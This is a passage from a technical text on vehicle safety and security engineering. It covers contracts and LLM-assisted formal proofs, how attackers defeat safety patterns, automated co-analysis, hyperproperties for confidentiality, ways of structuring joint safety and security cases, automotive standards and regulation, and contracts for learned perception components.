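The other fault is in how the argument combines two situations, in which the car ahead is either stationary or moving. Ramakrishna and colleagues state that both need sufficient evidence, yet they join the two branches with OR, which passes on the higher of the two confidence scores. If the scores were 0.8 and 0.3, the top claim would get 0.8 rather than the 0.3 that AND would give, although the braking must work in both situations.

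### Three questions for a reviewer

These examples fail in different ways, and a reviewer of a generated argument needs to ask about each separately.

| Question | Example of a failure | Who or what can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code meet the contract? | Automatic positioning stays on although the speed reading is above the limit | Tests or a proof |
| Does the contract say what was meant? | The contract refers to the speed reading, but the requirement concerns the real speed | People who know the intended use |
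| Does the argument follow? | Evidence for a camera closes a goal about recognising obstacles | Software for some steps, people for the rest |

The fuel gauge example has another mismatch, between the hazard and the figures meant to control it. The hazard is a gauge that reads too high, since the driver may then run out of fuel on a motorway. But the requirement and the contract limit deviations of "−5%" and "−1%" respectively, which would normally mean a reading that is too low. A program that compares only the two figures finds that they agree and misses the mismatch with the hazard.

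### Contracts and proofs written by language models

Large language models can now write contracts as well as proofs that code meets them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Function Contracts and Beyond*, present ACCORD, a system that does this for libraries written in the programming language C. A proof checker called Rocq accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. The work proceeds in five steps:

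1. A language model prepares the code and describes in plain words what each function needs from its callers and what it gives them in return.
2. People review this description, including the uses that each condition would exclude.
3. The model translates the approved description into formal contracts. A library has no main program to show how its functions belong together, so the model also writes an interface protocol, which specifies the calls permitted in each state.
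4. Several models write the proofs. If a proof fails, they look for a missing step, an error in the contract or a defect in the code. They must report a defect and not change the contract to hide it.
5. People compare the final contracts and protocol with the description they approved.

The interface protocol is needed because a contract can be true but useless to callers. In Li and colleagues' example, a function that counts the items in a list can assume that the list is short enough for the count to fit in an ordinary integer. The contract for the function that adds an item might guarantee only that the result is some list. The code meets this contract, but the contract doesn't establish how long the list is, so it can't be used to show that the next caller can safely count the items. To support the protocol, the contract must guarantee that the result is the old list with the new item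 at the front.

For each permitted call, ACCORD proves that the protocol meets the assumptions of the function's contract and that the contract's guarantees imply the protocol's guarantees. This is similar to the refinement check for components. A protocol that permitted no calls would pass trivially, so ACCORD also constructs a permitted sequence of calls that uses every function.

Li and colleagues applied ACCORD to seven cases with 259 functions in total. It proved memory safety for all of them, meaning that they never read, write or release memory they shouldn't. Some of the proofs go further:

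| Code | Functions | Proved in addition to memory safety | Human review (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 10 | Permitted calls fit together | 0.17 |
| Red-black tree (a search structure), first version | 12 | Nothing further | 3.62 |
| Encryption module from the Contiki operating system | 10 | Permitted calls fit together | 0.57 |
| Classic McEliece (encryption keys) | 138 | Permitted calls fit together | 4.00 |
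| SHA-256/224 (hashing) | 25 | Permitted calls fit together | 7.29 |
| ML-DSA (digital signatures) | 55 | Functional correctness | 8.00 |
| Red-black tree, second version | 9 | Functional correctness; permitted calls fit together | 2.00 |

Functional correctness means that the code computes the right result. For ML-DSA, the proofs cover successful runs of the internal procedures for creating keys, signing and verifying. They assume that an external hash function and two sampling routines work, and they do not show that signing always finishes or that the signatures are cryptographically secure.

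Human review took an estimated 25.65 hours in all, or about six minutes per function. Machine time was up to 2,695 hours, and the output was half a million lines of Rocq for 6,626 lines of C. Li and colleagues ran most cases only once, and some while still developing ACCORD, so another team's times could be quite different. Even so, the human effort of formalising contracts for such code is no longer a good general reason to leave them informal. The procedure also made a difference on the hashing code, where ACCORD proved all 25 functions and a general coding agent with the same language model proved 11, or 19 when it had a persistent goal.

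Li and colleagues compare ACCORD with two other projects from 2026 that prove properties of compiled machine code. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code proves security properties of a program built from the Signal messaging library. Anthropic and the company Theorem prove that 239 test programs for 123 libraries finish without crashing on any input below 64 MB.

The proofs establish whether the code meets the contract, if the model of the C language and the listed assumptions are right. People must still judge whether the contract matches what was intended. In a signature module outside the seven cases, ACCORD wrote a contract that required callers to choose an algorithm before storing random data. The proof for that function did not need this condition, but the condition led a reviewer to a sequence of calls that the code accepted but could not handle: store an empty buffer, choose the algorithm,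 then read 16 bytes from the buffer. The library's maintainers fixed the defect in August 2026.

A restriction can also leave a defect in the code. In Classic McEliece, a failed attempt to generate keys can leave part of the private key uninitialised, and a later comparison may read that part. The protocol forbids that comparison, so the proof succeeds, but a program that ignores the protocol could still trigger the defect.

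ACCORD's assurance case consists of linked contracts, proofs and review records rather than a GSN diagram. Engineers who cite it in a larger safety case must still argue that the calling program follows the protocol and that memory safety is relevant to the hazard. A language model can draft these claims too, but Rocq cannot check claims written in natural language, and Denney and Pai's structural checks do not test whether a claim is true.

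## How an attacker breaks the assumptions of safety patterns

A contract's guarantee applies only while its assumptions hold. Random faults violate an assumption by chance, often rarely enough that engineers can accept the remaining risk. An attacker looks for an input that violates the assumption and sends it as often as necessary.

A checksum is a short number that a sender calculates from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. If electrical noise turns a message into random data, a 16-bit checksum still matches about once in 65,536 times. A contract for the receiver could therefore assume that corruption is random and guarantee that the receiver accepts almost no corrupted messages. But an attacker who changes a message can also recalculate its checksum, which then matches every time. The receiver has not broken its contract, because the guarantee only covers random corruption.

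A message authentication code closes this gap, because only someone with the secret key can calculate it. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess, 2018) points out that messages with such a code don't need the checksum, since the code also reveals accidental corruption. The receiver's contract now assumes that the attacker does not have the key. Engineers can help make this assumption hold, unlike the assumption that an attacker behaves randomly.

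Security engineers can reuse only part of a safety analysis, because failure rates do not predict attacks. For example, safety engineers often list possible failures in a table and score each for severity and frequency. Nigam and colleagues point out that the severity score still helps engineers decide which attacks to consider first, but the frequency score is of little use.

### Redundant channels

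Suppose a braking system has two channels and works as long as either of them does. Each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail on the same demand is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

Now suppose that both channels run the same program and that a single flaw in it causes all the failures. The channels then always fail together, so the pair fails once in 1,000 demands, as often as one channel alone. If the shared flaw causes only a tenth of each channel's failures, the pair still fails about once in 10,000 demands, which is a hundred times the rate in the first calculation.

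These figures are averages over ordinary demands. If an attacker knows which input triggers the flaw, both channels fail every time the attacker sends it, and engineers could have tested the pair on a million ordinary demands without meeting that input. Channels with different designs are harder to defeat, because the attacker needs a working attack on each. But the attacker may be able to attack the part that compares their outputs instead.

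In an example from Nigam and colleagues, a voter fires an airbag only if the crash sensor and the gyroscope both indicate a crash. In the safety argument, the voter appears only in the branch about an airbag that fires when it shouldn't. An attacker can cause that hazard by forging both signals, which fires the airbag in a parked car, but can also cause the opposite hazard by disabling the voter, which stops the airbag from firing in a crash.

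### Threats to common safety patterns

Preschern, Kajtazovic and Kreiner (2013), in *Security Analysis of Safety Patterns*, looked for such weaknesses in 15 safety patterns. They used STRIDE, a list of threats from Microsoft whose name is made up of the initials of its six categories:

- **Spoofing:** pretending to be another person or component.
- **Tampering:** changing data or programs.
- **Repudiation:** denying having done something.
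- **Information disclosure:** revealing data to people who should not have it.
- **Denial of service:** making something unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege:** gaining rights that one should not have.

They considered tampering and denial of service for each connection in a pattern's diagram. For each processing element, they considered spoofing and elevation of privilege, because an attacker usually has to gain access to the element before changing or stopping it. They left out repudiation and information disclosure, since neither directly affects a safety function. The shorter list is easier to work through, but it can miss an indirect attack in which someone reads a secret key and then uses it to send forged commands.

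The analysis starts with a single-channel system, which faces six threats. An attacker could tamper with the input or the output, block either one, impersonate the channel or take it over. The analysis then classifies these threats by what a successful attack would do. An attack is critical to safety if it can change the output at will, less serious if it can only force the system into a safe state, and harmless to safety if the output stays the same. All six threats to the single channel are critical. A safety pattern can move some of them into a less serious category, but it also adds parts that an attacker can target.

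| Pattern | What Preschern and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Two or three identical channels | Whoever can compromise one channel can probably compromise the others with little extra effort. The switch or voter is a single point of failure. |
| Two channels with different designs | An attacker has to defeat both channels, but the switch is still a single point of failure. |
| Monitor-Actuator | Most attacks lead to a safe state. The only single attack that defeats the pattern is to change the system's input or output directly. |
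| Watchdog timer | The same attacks work as on a single channel, except that denial of service now leads to a safe state. |

The monitor in a Monitor-Actuator pattern is vulnerable to false input because it calculates the expected output from the same input as the main channel. The cars in the platooning case have this weakness, since their monitor and controller share sensors. A sensor fault might produce an absurd distance that the monitor would detect, but an attacker can choose a plausible one.

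The "safe state" category also deserves caution, because an attacker who can trigger the safe state can do so at the worst moment, such as just after take-off in the case of the aircraft's throttle monitor.

Preschern and colleagues recorded the threats to each pattern in a GSN diagram. The top goal is that the system keeps performing its safety function during an attack, and each sub-goal is to prevent one critical threat or a dangerous combination of lesser ones. The sub-goals remain undeveloped until someone applies the pattern to a real system. Security engineers more often use attack trees, which break an attack into the steps that could achieve it. Preschern and colleagues preferred GSN because it also connects each threat to its countermeasure.

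They tried the method on a device that protects an electrical substation from excessive voltage. Two processors run differently written software on separate sets of sensor data, and a chip switches to the backup processor if the main one fails its self-test. They went through each sub-goal in turn:

- Nobody can block the fault detector over the network, because it has direct wiring to the processors. They kept this goal in the diagram and added the reason.
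- The sensor unit sends its readings over Ethernet, so they put it on a separate network that an attacker cannot access.
- An attacker could take over a processor by sending it a malicious software update, so the device checks the integrity of updates.
- They proposed thorough tests of the processors, switch and fault detector as further evidence against a takeover.

If the diagram keeps a threat along with the reason it doesn't apply, a reviewer can see which goal loses its support when somebody connects the separate network to the office network. The tests are weaker evidence, because testers try only the attacks they can think of. The update connection is a bigger concern, since it is not part of the original pattern and leads to both processors. If both accept updates signed with the same key, someone who steals that key can replace both programs, however different they are.

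### Checking patterns with logic rules

Preschern and colleagues did their analysis by hand. Dantas, Kondeva and Nigam (2020), in *Less Manual Work for Safety Engineers*, began to automate this kind of reasoning, at first for safety alone. They describe components, hazards and patterns in a domain-specific language, a small formal language for one kind of task. A logic-programming engine called DLV then works out which hazards the patterns control. It treats a hazard as uncontrolled unless a rule shows that it is controlled. If a hazard has several causes, the patterns must address all of them for it to count as controlled.

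One example is a cruise control that could fail because of its distance sensor, speed sensor or control software. DLV found five combinations of patterns that would control all the hazards. One combination uses three of each sensor and adds a monitor to the control software and a watchdog for the whole system.

Their other example resembles the charging system that Amorim and colleagues studied, in which a firewall might block the signal to stop charging. In one of the four solutions DLV found, the battery management system sends the signal both through the firewall and by a direct route. The direct route reduces the hazard, but if an intruder could send messages back along it, the firewall would be useless. The 2020 rules could not check this because they did not model an intruder.

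Dantas and Nigam added one in their later work on the headlamp system. The more serious hazard in that example is that the headlamp goes out while somebody is driving at night. The safety goal is that the system keeps working after the first wrong output from the body control unit, which passes on the driver's commands, and enters a safe state after the second. The program checks such a goal in four steps:

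1. A pattern avoids a failure if it protects the faulty component and can handle that type of failure, such as a wrong output or no output.
2. The patterns prevent a combination of failures if they avoid at least one failure in it.
3. They control a hazard if they prevent every combination of failures that leads to it.
4. They satisfy the safety goal if the weakest protection among them is at least as strong as the goal requires.

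The two redundant pairs that the program recommends for the body control unit pass this check. A Monitor-Actuator pattern would not, because it shuts the unit down after the first failure it detects.

The program also turns each failure into a possible threat. An attack on an output's integrity is dangerous if a wrong output is, and an attack on its availability is dangerous if a missing output is. The threat becomes real if an intruder can reach the component. The search starts at the parts of the car that outsiders can access, here the diagnostic connector, the cellular link and Bluetooth. An intruder who reaches a computer can also reach any network bus it writes to, and from there any computer that reads from the bus. One path leads from Bluetooth through the navigation system and the gateway to the body control unit.

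With three entry points and two targets, the program finds six threats. One target is the bus between the body control unit and the lamp's power switch. Dantas and Nigam ignored failure of this bus in the safety analysis because such a fault is very unlikely. But an intruder with access to the bus can easily disable it, so the same failure is now a threat. The program recommends a firewall between the gateway and the bus, which lies on all six paths.

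### How each kind of pattern affects the other

Two more sets of rules cover the side effects of patterns. A safety pattern creates a possible threat because an intruder might disable its monitor or fault detector. In the headlamp system, no intruder can reach the camera's monitor. An intruder can reach the body control unit's fault detectors, but the firewall already protects them.

A security pattern can introduce a fault, such as a firewall blocking genuine messages. The rules check whether a component that can cause a hazard depends on those messages. A faulty firewall in the headlamp system could disrupt a software update sent over Bluetooth, but it would probably not put the lamp out, because the lamp works without messages from outside the system.

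These results depend on how accurately and completely the car is described. DLV assumes a fact is false unless it is stated or follows from a rule. This is cautious for hazards, which count as uncontrolled until a rule shows otherwise, but it can make the program miss attacks. If an engineer forgets to list a wireless tyre-pressure sensor as open to outsiders, the program finds no attack that starts there. The program can also raise false alarms, because it ignores encryption and the contents of messages. When it reports that a firewall mitigates a threat, it has checked only that a suitable type of pattern lies on the path, not whether the firewall's rules would stop the attack.

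Pattern descriptions can also contain mistakes. In Dantas and Nigam's logic rule for the Monitor-Actuator pattern, the monitor catches "most" failures, but their table for the same pattern uses the value that means "all".

Engineers still have to judge the new faults and threats themselves. If they add another pattern to deal with one, such as a second firewall written by a different team, they have to examine that pattern's side effects too. In an industrial example with eight faults, the program took about ten minutes to list every solution. Dantas and Nigam have not yet measured how the time grows with larger systems.

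*Enabling the Automation of Safety and Security Co-Analysis through Lightweight Semantics* (Gil Dantas, 2024) connects this work to a model of how vehicles in a platoon behave when an intruder between the leader and the followers can block messages or insert false ones. A program searches for a sequence of events that ends in a crash, first without protection and then with a monitor in each follower that rejects implausible messages. This search can test whether a countermeasure prevents the crash, which rules about components and connections cannot do. People still have to estimate how difficult each attack would be.

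### Security properties of single runs

The rules for turning failures into threats cover integrity and availability but leave out confidentiality. Confidentiality is also difficult to express in ordinary contracts, which judge each behaviour of a component separately. Many other security requirements can be judged this way. A contract could protect integrity by guaranteeing that the controller acts only on commands with a valid signature, and it could ensure timely delivery by setting a time limit, like the one suggested earlier for the gateway. A recording of a single run is enough to show a violation of either guarantee.

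*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) also gives as examples access control and the requirement that every request eventually receives a response. A contract can express the second, but no component can meet it if an attacker jams the radio forever, so the contract needs an assumption about what the attacker can do.

Confidentiality often means noninterference, the requirement that a secret has no effect on what an outsider can observe. Suppose a component's only input is a secret bit and its output is a public bit. In one recorded run, both bits are 1. Nobody can tell from this run whether the component leaks the secret, because that depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been 0.

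The same example shows why no set of permitted behaviours can express noninterference. A component that always outputs 0 is harmless, so the set must permit output 0 with either secret. A component that always outputs 1 is also harmless, so the set must permit output 1 with either secret. The set then contains all four combinations of secret and output, so it also permits a component that copies the secret to the output. A stricter contract that required the output always to be 0 would prevent the leak, but it would also rule out the harmless component that always outputs 1.

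A definition of noninterference therefore has to compare runs. In the version that Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, use, a component M satisfies it if, for every two runs σ and σ′ of M,

L₀(σ) = L₀(σ′) implies L_f(σ) = L_f(σ′)

Here L₀ is the public part of the memory at the start of a run and L_f is the public part at the end. If two runs look the same to an outsider at the start, they must look the same at the end, whatever the secrets were.

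Clarkson and Schneider call this more general kind of requirement a hyperproperty. A system T satisfies an ordinary property P if T ⊆ P, as with the guarantee of a saturated contract. A hyperproperty H is a set of whole systems, and T satisfies it if T ∈ H. Some integrity and timing requirements also need this form. One is that an untrusted input does not influence a command. Another is that the average response time over all runs is below one second, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

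Refinement is less dependable for preserving secrecy than for preserving ordinary guarantees. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with no rule for choosing among them. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs do not depend on secrets. A supplier could refine it into a system that always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the new system was already possible in the old one, so no ordinary guarantee fails, yet the new system reveals the secret. An engineer who approves a replacement part using the refinement check for ordinary contracts therefore cannot assume that it keeps secrets as well as the old part did.

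Noninterference as defined above survives refinement, because removing runs cannot create a pair that breaks the rule. But the definition is stricter, so it rejects Clarkson and Schneider's original system even before refinement, as well as a harmless system whose public output varies at random.

### Contracts between sets of components

Hypercontracts extend contracts to hyperproperties. A hypercontract contains a set of permitted environments and a set of permitted implementations. Each member of these sets is a whole component with all its behaviours, so a hypercontract can permit the component that always outputs 0 and the one that always outputs 1 while excluding the one that copies the secret. Incer and colleagues define refinement, composition and the quotient for hypercontracts, and show that ordinary assume-guarantee contracts are a special case.

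The paper demonstrates the quotient on a system with a public input and a secret input, whose output must not reveal the secret to ordinary users. Of the two existing components, the first computes the right function of the public input when the secret is zero, and the second computes the same function when the secret is not zero. Outside those cases each may output anything, so either could leak the secret if users saw its output directly. The quotient gives the contract for the missing third component. One design that meets this contract passes on the first component's output when the secret is zero and the second's otherwise, so the final output is always the same function of the public input. Checking each component separately might have ruled out the third because it reads the secret, even though the complete system does not leak it.

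The calculations can become large. Incer and colleagues represent some sets of components by listing only their largest members, those that allow the most behaviours. Composing a set with 3 such members and a set with 4 can give a set with 12, and the quotient of the first by the second can have up to 3⁴ = 81. Other tools avoid contracts and check the finished system directly. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for hyperproperties and algorithms that verify systems against them, monitor running systems or construct systems that satisfy them.

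A hypercontract can prevent only the leaks that its model of behaviour includes. The example with three components does not model time. If the second component were slower than the first, a user could measure the delay and learn whether the secret was zero, even though the output itself reveals nothing.

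## How safety and security claims are argued together

A gateway that delays a braking message affects both the safety case and the security case, so engineers have to decide where to address it. They can write one argument for both concerns, two separate arguments, or two arguments that refer to each other. *Safe & Sec Case Patterns* (Taguchi, Souma and Nishihara, 2015) collects such layouts from research and industrial standards and presents them in GSN. The patterns cover only the early stages of development, from finding hazards and threats to choosing countermeasures. Taguchi and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept that still needs real case studies.

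### One claim in three layouts

The platooning example can show how the layouts differ. A car travelling 5 m behind another at 20 m/s must start to brake within 0.15 seconds of the car ahead to keep a 2 m gap. Suppose the radio, controller and brakes together take 0.13 seconds, and engineers add a signature check to the gateway, which takes another 0.04 seconds. The car reacts after 0.17 seconds and stops 5 − 20 × 0.17 = 1.6 m behind the car ahead, so the security measure violates the safety goal.

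In a merged argument, the security goals are part of the safety case:

- **Goal:** the car stays at least 2 m behind the car ahead.
  - **Goal:** faults do not make it brake too late.
  - **Goal:** forged messages do not make it brake too late.

The same people review both branches, so they have a good chance of noticing the delay. They are more likely to miss attacks that cause no hazard, such as the theft of location data. Taguchi and colleagues consider this layout plausible only if engineers leave aside privacy and other security issues unrelated to safety. Reviewers can also easily overlook the theft of a signing key because the theft itself causes no hazard, although the thief can later use the key to forge braking messages.

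With two separate arguments, the same system looks like this:

- **Goal (safety case):** the car stays at least 2 m behind the car ahead despite faults.
  - **Goal:** it starts to brake within 0.15 seconds.
- **Goal (security case):** the car acts only on messages from authorised senders.
  - **Goal:** the gateway checks the signature on every message.

The conflict can go unnoticed even when both cases have good evidence. The safety engineers took their 0.13-second measurement before the gateway had its signature check, and the security case contains no time limit. Some problems, such as a jammed radio, may also be left out of both cases. Jamming is neither a fault nor a forged message, so each team may assume the other has dealt with it. Taguchi and colleagues include this layout because an industry may demand two separate documents, as the car industry seemed to be doing in 2015.

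Cross-references can connect the two cases in both directions:

- **Goal (safety case):** the car stays at least 2 m behind the car ahead.
  - **Goal:** it starts to brake within 0.15 seconds, including all checks on messages.
  - **Away goal:** the car acts only on messages from authorised senders.
- **Goal (security case):** the car acts only on messages from authorised senders.
  - **Goal:** the gateway checks the signature on every message.
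  - **Away goal:** the car starts to brake within 0.15 seconds, including all checks on messages.

The goal about braking time depends only on measurements, so the argument is not circular. Anyone who changes the signature check can now see which safety goal to re-examine. However, the references cover only the dependencies that somebody thought of, so the cases can look fully connected when they are not.

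Taguchi and colleagues could not find an example of two-way references, though they thought the idea plausible. They did find weaker connections:

| Connection | How it works | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| One-way reference, as in the aircraft security standard DO-326A | The security case refers to the hazards in the safety case | The effect of the signature check on braking, because the safety case does not refer back |
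| Trade-off analysis | A third argument compares the chosen safety measures with the chosen security measures | Conflicts with anything on neither list |
| Common list of losses, as in SafSec, guidance sponsored by the UK Ministry of Defence | Hazards and threats go into one list | The difference between a rare fault and an attack that somebody can repeat at will |

### Warg and Skoglund's patterns for automated driving

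Warg and Skoglund (2019), in *Argument Patterns for Multi-Concern Assurance of Connected Automated Driving Systems*, use two-way references. Their subject is cars that drive themselves and exchange data with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Safety engineers usually try to keep the safety-related part of a system small and isolated, but this is difficult when the function is driving itself, which involves much of the car. The patterns organise the argument along four dimensions:

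- **Lifecycle:** the stages from the first concept through design and testing to maintenance.
- **Standards:** the requirements that each part of the argument fulfils.
- **Concerns:** safety, security and any others, such as availability, and how they affect one another.
- **Component structure:** parts that suppliers develop before they know which vehicle will use them. Warg and Skoglund call such a part an "element out of context".

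In the concept stage, each concern has its own argument module, and concerns that affect each other also share an interplay module. This module has to show that the company has a process for managing the interplay and that engineers have found the dependencies and added them to the requirements. Each dependency then appears as an away goal beside the requirement it affects.

Another pattern repeats these links at each more detailed level of the design, because a conflict may not be visible at first. For example, "authenticate all messages" and "brake in time" conflict only if somebody chooses a slow algorithm or processor. Safety and security still affect each other after the car is on sale. Security engineers may need to send updates over the air to close newly discovered holes, and they have to make sure that an update cannot make the car unsafe.

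The number of interplay modules can grow quickly because each pair of concerns may need its own. With n concerns there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two concerns need at most one pairwise module and five need at most ten.

Warg and Skoglund use GSN's hollow-headed arrow to show a dependency between two concerns, following a proposal from the AMASS project. This arrow normally points to context, so a reader could mistake a claim that needs support for background information, which is the kind of ambiguity that worried Rushby.

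The patterns were tried on a positioning unit, a satellite navigation receiver that uses correction data for greater precision. The unit was designed as an element out of context, using ISO 26262 and a working draft of the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, and then matched to a hypothetical motorway autopilot. One requirement was that the autopilot may be switched on only on roads certified for automated driving. The safety analysis made this a safety goal because the car's behaviour on other roads is undefined. The threat analysis added a security goal to protect the position data against spoofing so that the safety goal holds. The argument links the two goals, and also links the more detailed requirements beneath them.

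The positioning unit's supplier does not know about the autopilot, so an argument contract has to show that the unit's case for safety, security and their interplay applies to this car. For example, if the supplier assumed that correction data arrive over an authenticated link, the car maker has to provide one.

The trial shows that the patterns can record a dependency that engineers already know about, but it did not test whether the patterns help them find others. For instance, engineers who protect against spoofing still have to decide what the car should do if somebody jams the receiver while the autopilot is driving.

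### Whether to keep the arguments separate

Warg and Skoglund prefer a few well-defined points of contact to a single process for all concerns, citing research by Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly as well as their own experience. Frequent coordination between safety and security specialists takes effort, and an argument that covers everything can become too large to understand. Separate arguments are also easier to revise. If a new attack invalidates some security evidence, engineers can update the security case and follow its references to the affected safety goals, without changing the rest of the safety case.

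fortiss, a research institute in Munich, describes the cost of separation in a white paper. When teams combine their work only late in development, few solutions to a conflict remain. Security engineers may have proposed mechanisms with unreasonable delays because they did not consider the safety argument. According to fortiss, the result is higher costs, delays and systems that are both less safe and less secure.

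This is a strong objection to the teams consulting each other late, but it doesn't require them to merge their arguments. They can keep separate cases and still discuss the braking time before anyone chooses a signature algorithm.

### Choosing a security pattern after a safety pattern

Amorim and colleagues propose a workflow for finding such conflicts when engineers build a system from design patterns. ISO 26262 already recommends established design patterns for software at every integrity level. The workflow begins once the functional and technical concepts are complete:

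1. Safety engineers choose a safety pattern that fits the safety requirements and adapt it to the architecture.
2. Security engineers look for vulnerabilities in the new architecture, especially any that the safety pattern introduced, and choose a security pattern.
3. Safety engineers check how the security pattern affects safety, and whether an attack could cause failures that the safety pattern does not handle.
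4. If they change the design, security engineers check the change for new vulnerabilities. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until neither team needs another change.

Amorim and colleagues put safety first because they are interested in security mainly as a way to protect safety. They also want the architecture to be nearly finished before the security work starts, since later changes could create new vulnerabilities or bypass existing protections. But fortiss warns that fewer options remain by then.

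The repeated checks are "lightweight", meaning engineers re-examine only what changed and how it affects the rest of the system. This saves work, but a change can invalidate an assumption that nobody recorded. Dantas and Nigam automate part of this re-analysis with the rules from the previous section.

The automotive case is the hybrid car's charging system. If the battery management system misjudges the state of charge, the battery may overcharge and explode. Amorim and colleagues rate this hazard at integrity level C and choose a Monitor-Actuator pattern, because the car is parked and can safely disconnect the battery. Level C is above Dantas and Nigam's limit for this pattern, so the choice would need a stronger justification.

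For the security analysis, Amorim and colleagues draw how data flow between the components and mark the boundary between the car and the outside world. The two safety channels only send data, so an attacker cannot reach them directly. But the charging interface shares a network with the powertrain, and someone who tampers with the external charger could send malicious messages to both. They therefore place a security gateway between the charger and the network, and keep it separate from the monitor so that updating the gateway does not directly affect the safety pattern.

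The safety engineers then re-examine the command to stop charging, which the gateway might block or delay. They also learn from the security analysis that the safety functions in the charging interface would not be enough during an attack. They add a fail-safe device at the interface and connect it to the monitor, which requires extra hardware. The security engineers find no new vulnerabilities in this change, so the process ends after one round.

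The fail-safe device could also help if the gateway blocks the stop command, provided that the device's connection to the monitor does not pass through the gateway. The security analysis assumes that every attack starts outside the car, so its result does not cover an attacker who has already taken over another computer on the internal network.

Martin, Macher and colleagues (2020) present the workflow in the journal article *Combined automotive safety and security pattern engineering approach*, with an automotive case study and several use scenarios. They intend it for engineers who are not experts. A catalogue can help these engineers choose a pattern, but somebody still has to recognise a new vulnerability when the design changes.

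### What ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 require

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), defines a cybersecurity case as a "structured argument supported by evidence to state that risks are not unreasonable". The definition does not prescribe a notation or mention the safety case. Packt's *Product release*, a section of a practitioners' handbook, explains that a team needs both a cybersecurity case and a cybersecurity assessment to get release approval.

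ISO/SAE 21434 considers one item at a time, such as the electronics and software for braking. For a whole vehicle, it suggests considering the set of cases for the separate items, which could miss conflicts between them. Ruddle's *Towards an ISO/SAE 21434 vehicle cybersecurity case* proposes an outline for a vehicle-level case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) finds that earlier methods for building security cases did not adequately meet the industry's needs, and presents CASCADE, a method that follows the standard.

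The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is still current. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on the second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, without changing the standard's scope or structure. The new edition is due to include more guidance on parts developed out of context, such as the positioning unit.

In countries that apply Regulation 155, manufacturers are legally required to get approval for the cybersecurity of each vehicle type. The current text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), includes amendments that took effect on 10 January 2025. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) reports that a UN working party has adopted a further amendment to clarify the regulation's scope, and that this amendment goes to a vote in March 2027.

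The main text of the regulation never mentions a cybersecurity case, but the manufacturer has to provide most of what one would contain:

- a risk assessment of the vehicle type, including its interactions with external systems
- a description of the countermeasures and how they address the risks
- the security tests and their results
- an account of how the manufacturer dealt with risks from suppliers

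The approval authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle to confirm that it has the documented measures. The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, the countermeasures are inadequate or the manufacturer did too little testing.

An annex to the regulation lists threats that every risk assessment must consider. These include forged satellite navigation messages, blocked messages between vehicles and interference with charging equipment, so the list covers attacks on all three examples in this section. The manufacturer must also consider whether an attack could affect the vehicle's safe operation, but the main text does not explicitly require it to show that a countermeasure leaves the safety requirements intact. A manufacturer could therefore meet the regulation's wording with one-way references, and would have to deal with the slow signature check in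 its safety work.

### What a joint case can establish and how it ages

A joint case can show that engineers have dealt with every threat they identified and that the countermeasures do not violate the safety requirements. In the braking example, it would contain evidence that the gateway rejects forged messages and that the car still reacts within 0.15 seconds.

A security argument cannot show that no unknown attack exists. Regulation 155 requires an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the threats in its annex and "any other relevant risk". An assessor can check the assessment against the annex line by line, but no such list exists for the other risks. Penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attacks, cannot rule out unknown attacks either.

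Security evidence can also become outdated while the car stays the same. ISO/SAE expresses risk in terms of an attack's impact and its feasibility, meaning how easily somebody could carry it out. If someone publishes a cheap tool for forging satellite signals, an attack on the positioning unit becomes more feasible, though its impact is unchanged. The old test results are still accurate, but they may no longer support the claim that the risk is reasonable. Since no component has changed, nothing would automatically trigger a search for affected contracts, so somebody has to notice the tool and follow the reference from the anti-spoofing goal to the safety goal about certified roads.

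Manufacturers therefore have to keep watching for new attacks. UNECE requires them to monitor vehicles in use, keep the risk assessment current and report at least once a year whether their countermeasures still work. The certificate for a manufacturer's cybersecurity management system is valid for at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it earlier. *Gap analysis of ISO/SAE 21434* (2023) finds that the industry's early efforts concentrated on threat analysis during development and paid less attention to handling vulnerabilities and incidents.

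Cars often stay on the road long after production ends. ISO/SAE 21434 covers vulnerability management until cybersecurity support ends. Regulation 155 goes further and requires the management system to also cover the period from the end of production until no vehicle of that type is still in operation.

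## Why learned components do not fit ordinary contracts

The contracts in the earlier sections describe components designed to a specification. A learned component, such as a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, gets its behaviour from training on examples, so nobody writes down the rule it follows. Engineers like such networks because they work without a detailed specification, but a contract needs one.

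Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, give the network a contract anyway. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, write it as

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here M(i) is the network's output for image i, and it must meet the guarantees G whenever the image meets the assumptions A. This is the satisfaction condition from the second section, applied to images instead of whole drives. In Burton and colleagues' case study, the guarantees limit the rates of missed pedestrians and false alarms, and the distance between a detection and the person's true position. One assumption is that street furniture or a baby stroller may hide part of a person.

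### What counts as a pedestrian

To check G, engineers need the right answer for every image. They can check a pedal sensor against a more accurate instrument, but no instrument measures whether something is a pedestrian. Somebody has to decide whether "pedestrian" covers a person on a scooter, a reflection in a shop window or a mechanic lying partly under a van. Burton and Herd use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what a specification states.

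In practice, the labels on the training and test images serve as the definition. If the people who labelled them left out wheelchair users, a network that ignores wheelchair users can get a perfect score.

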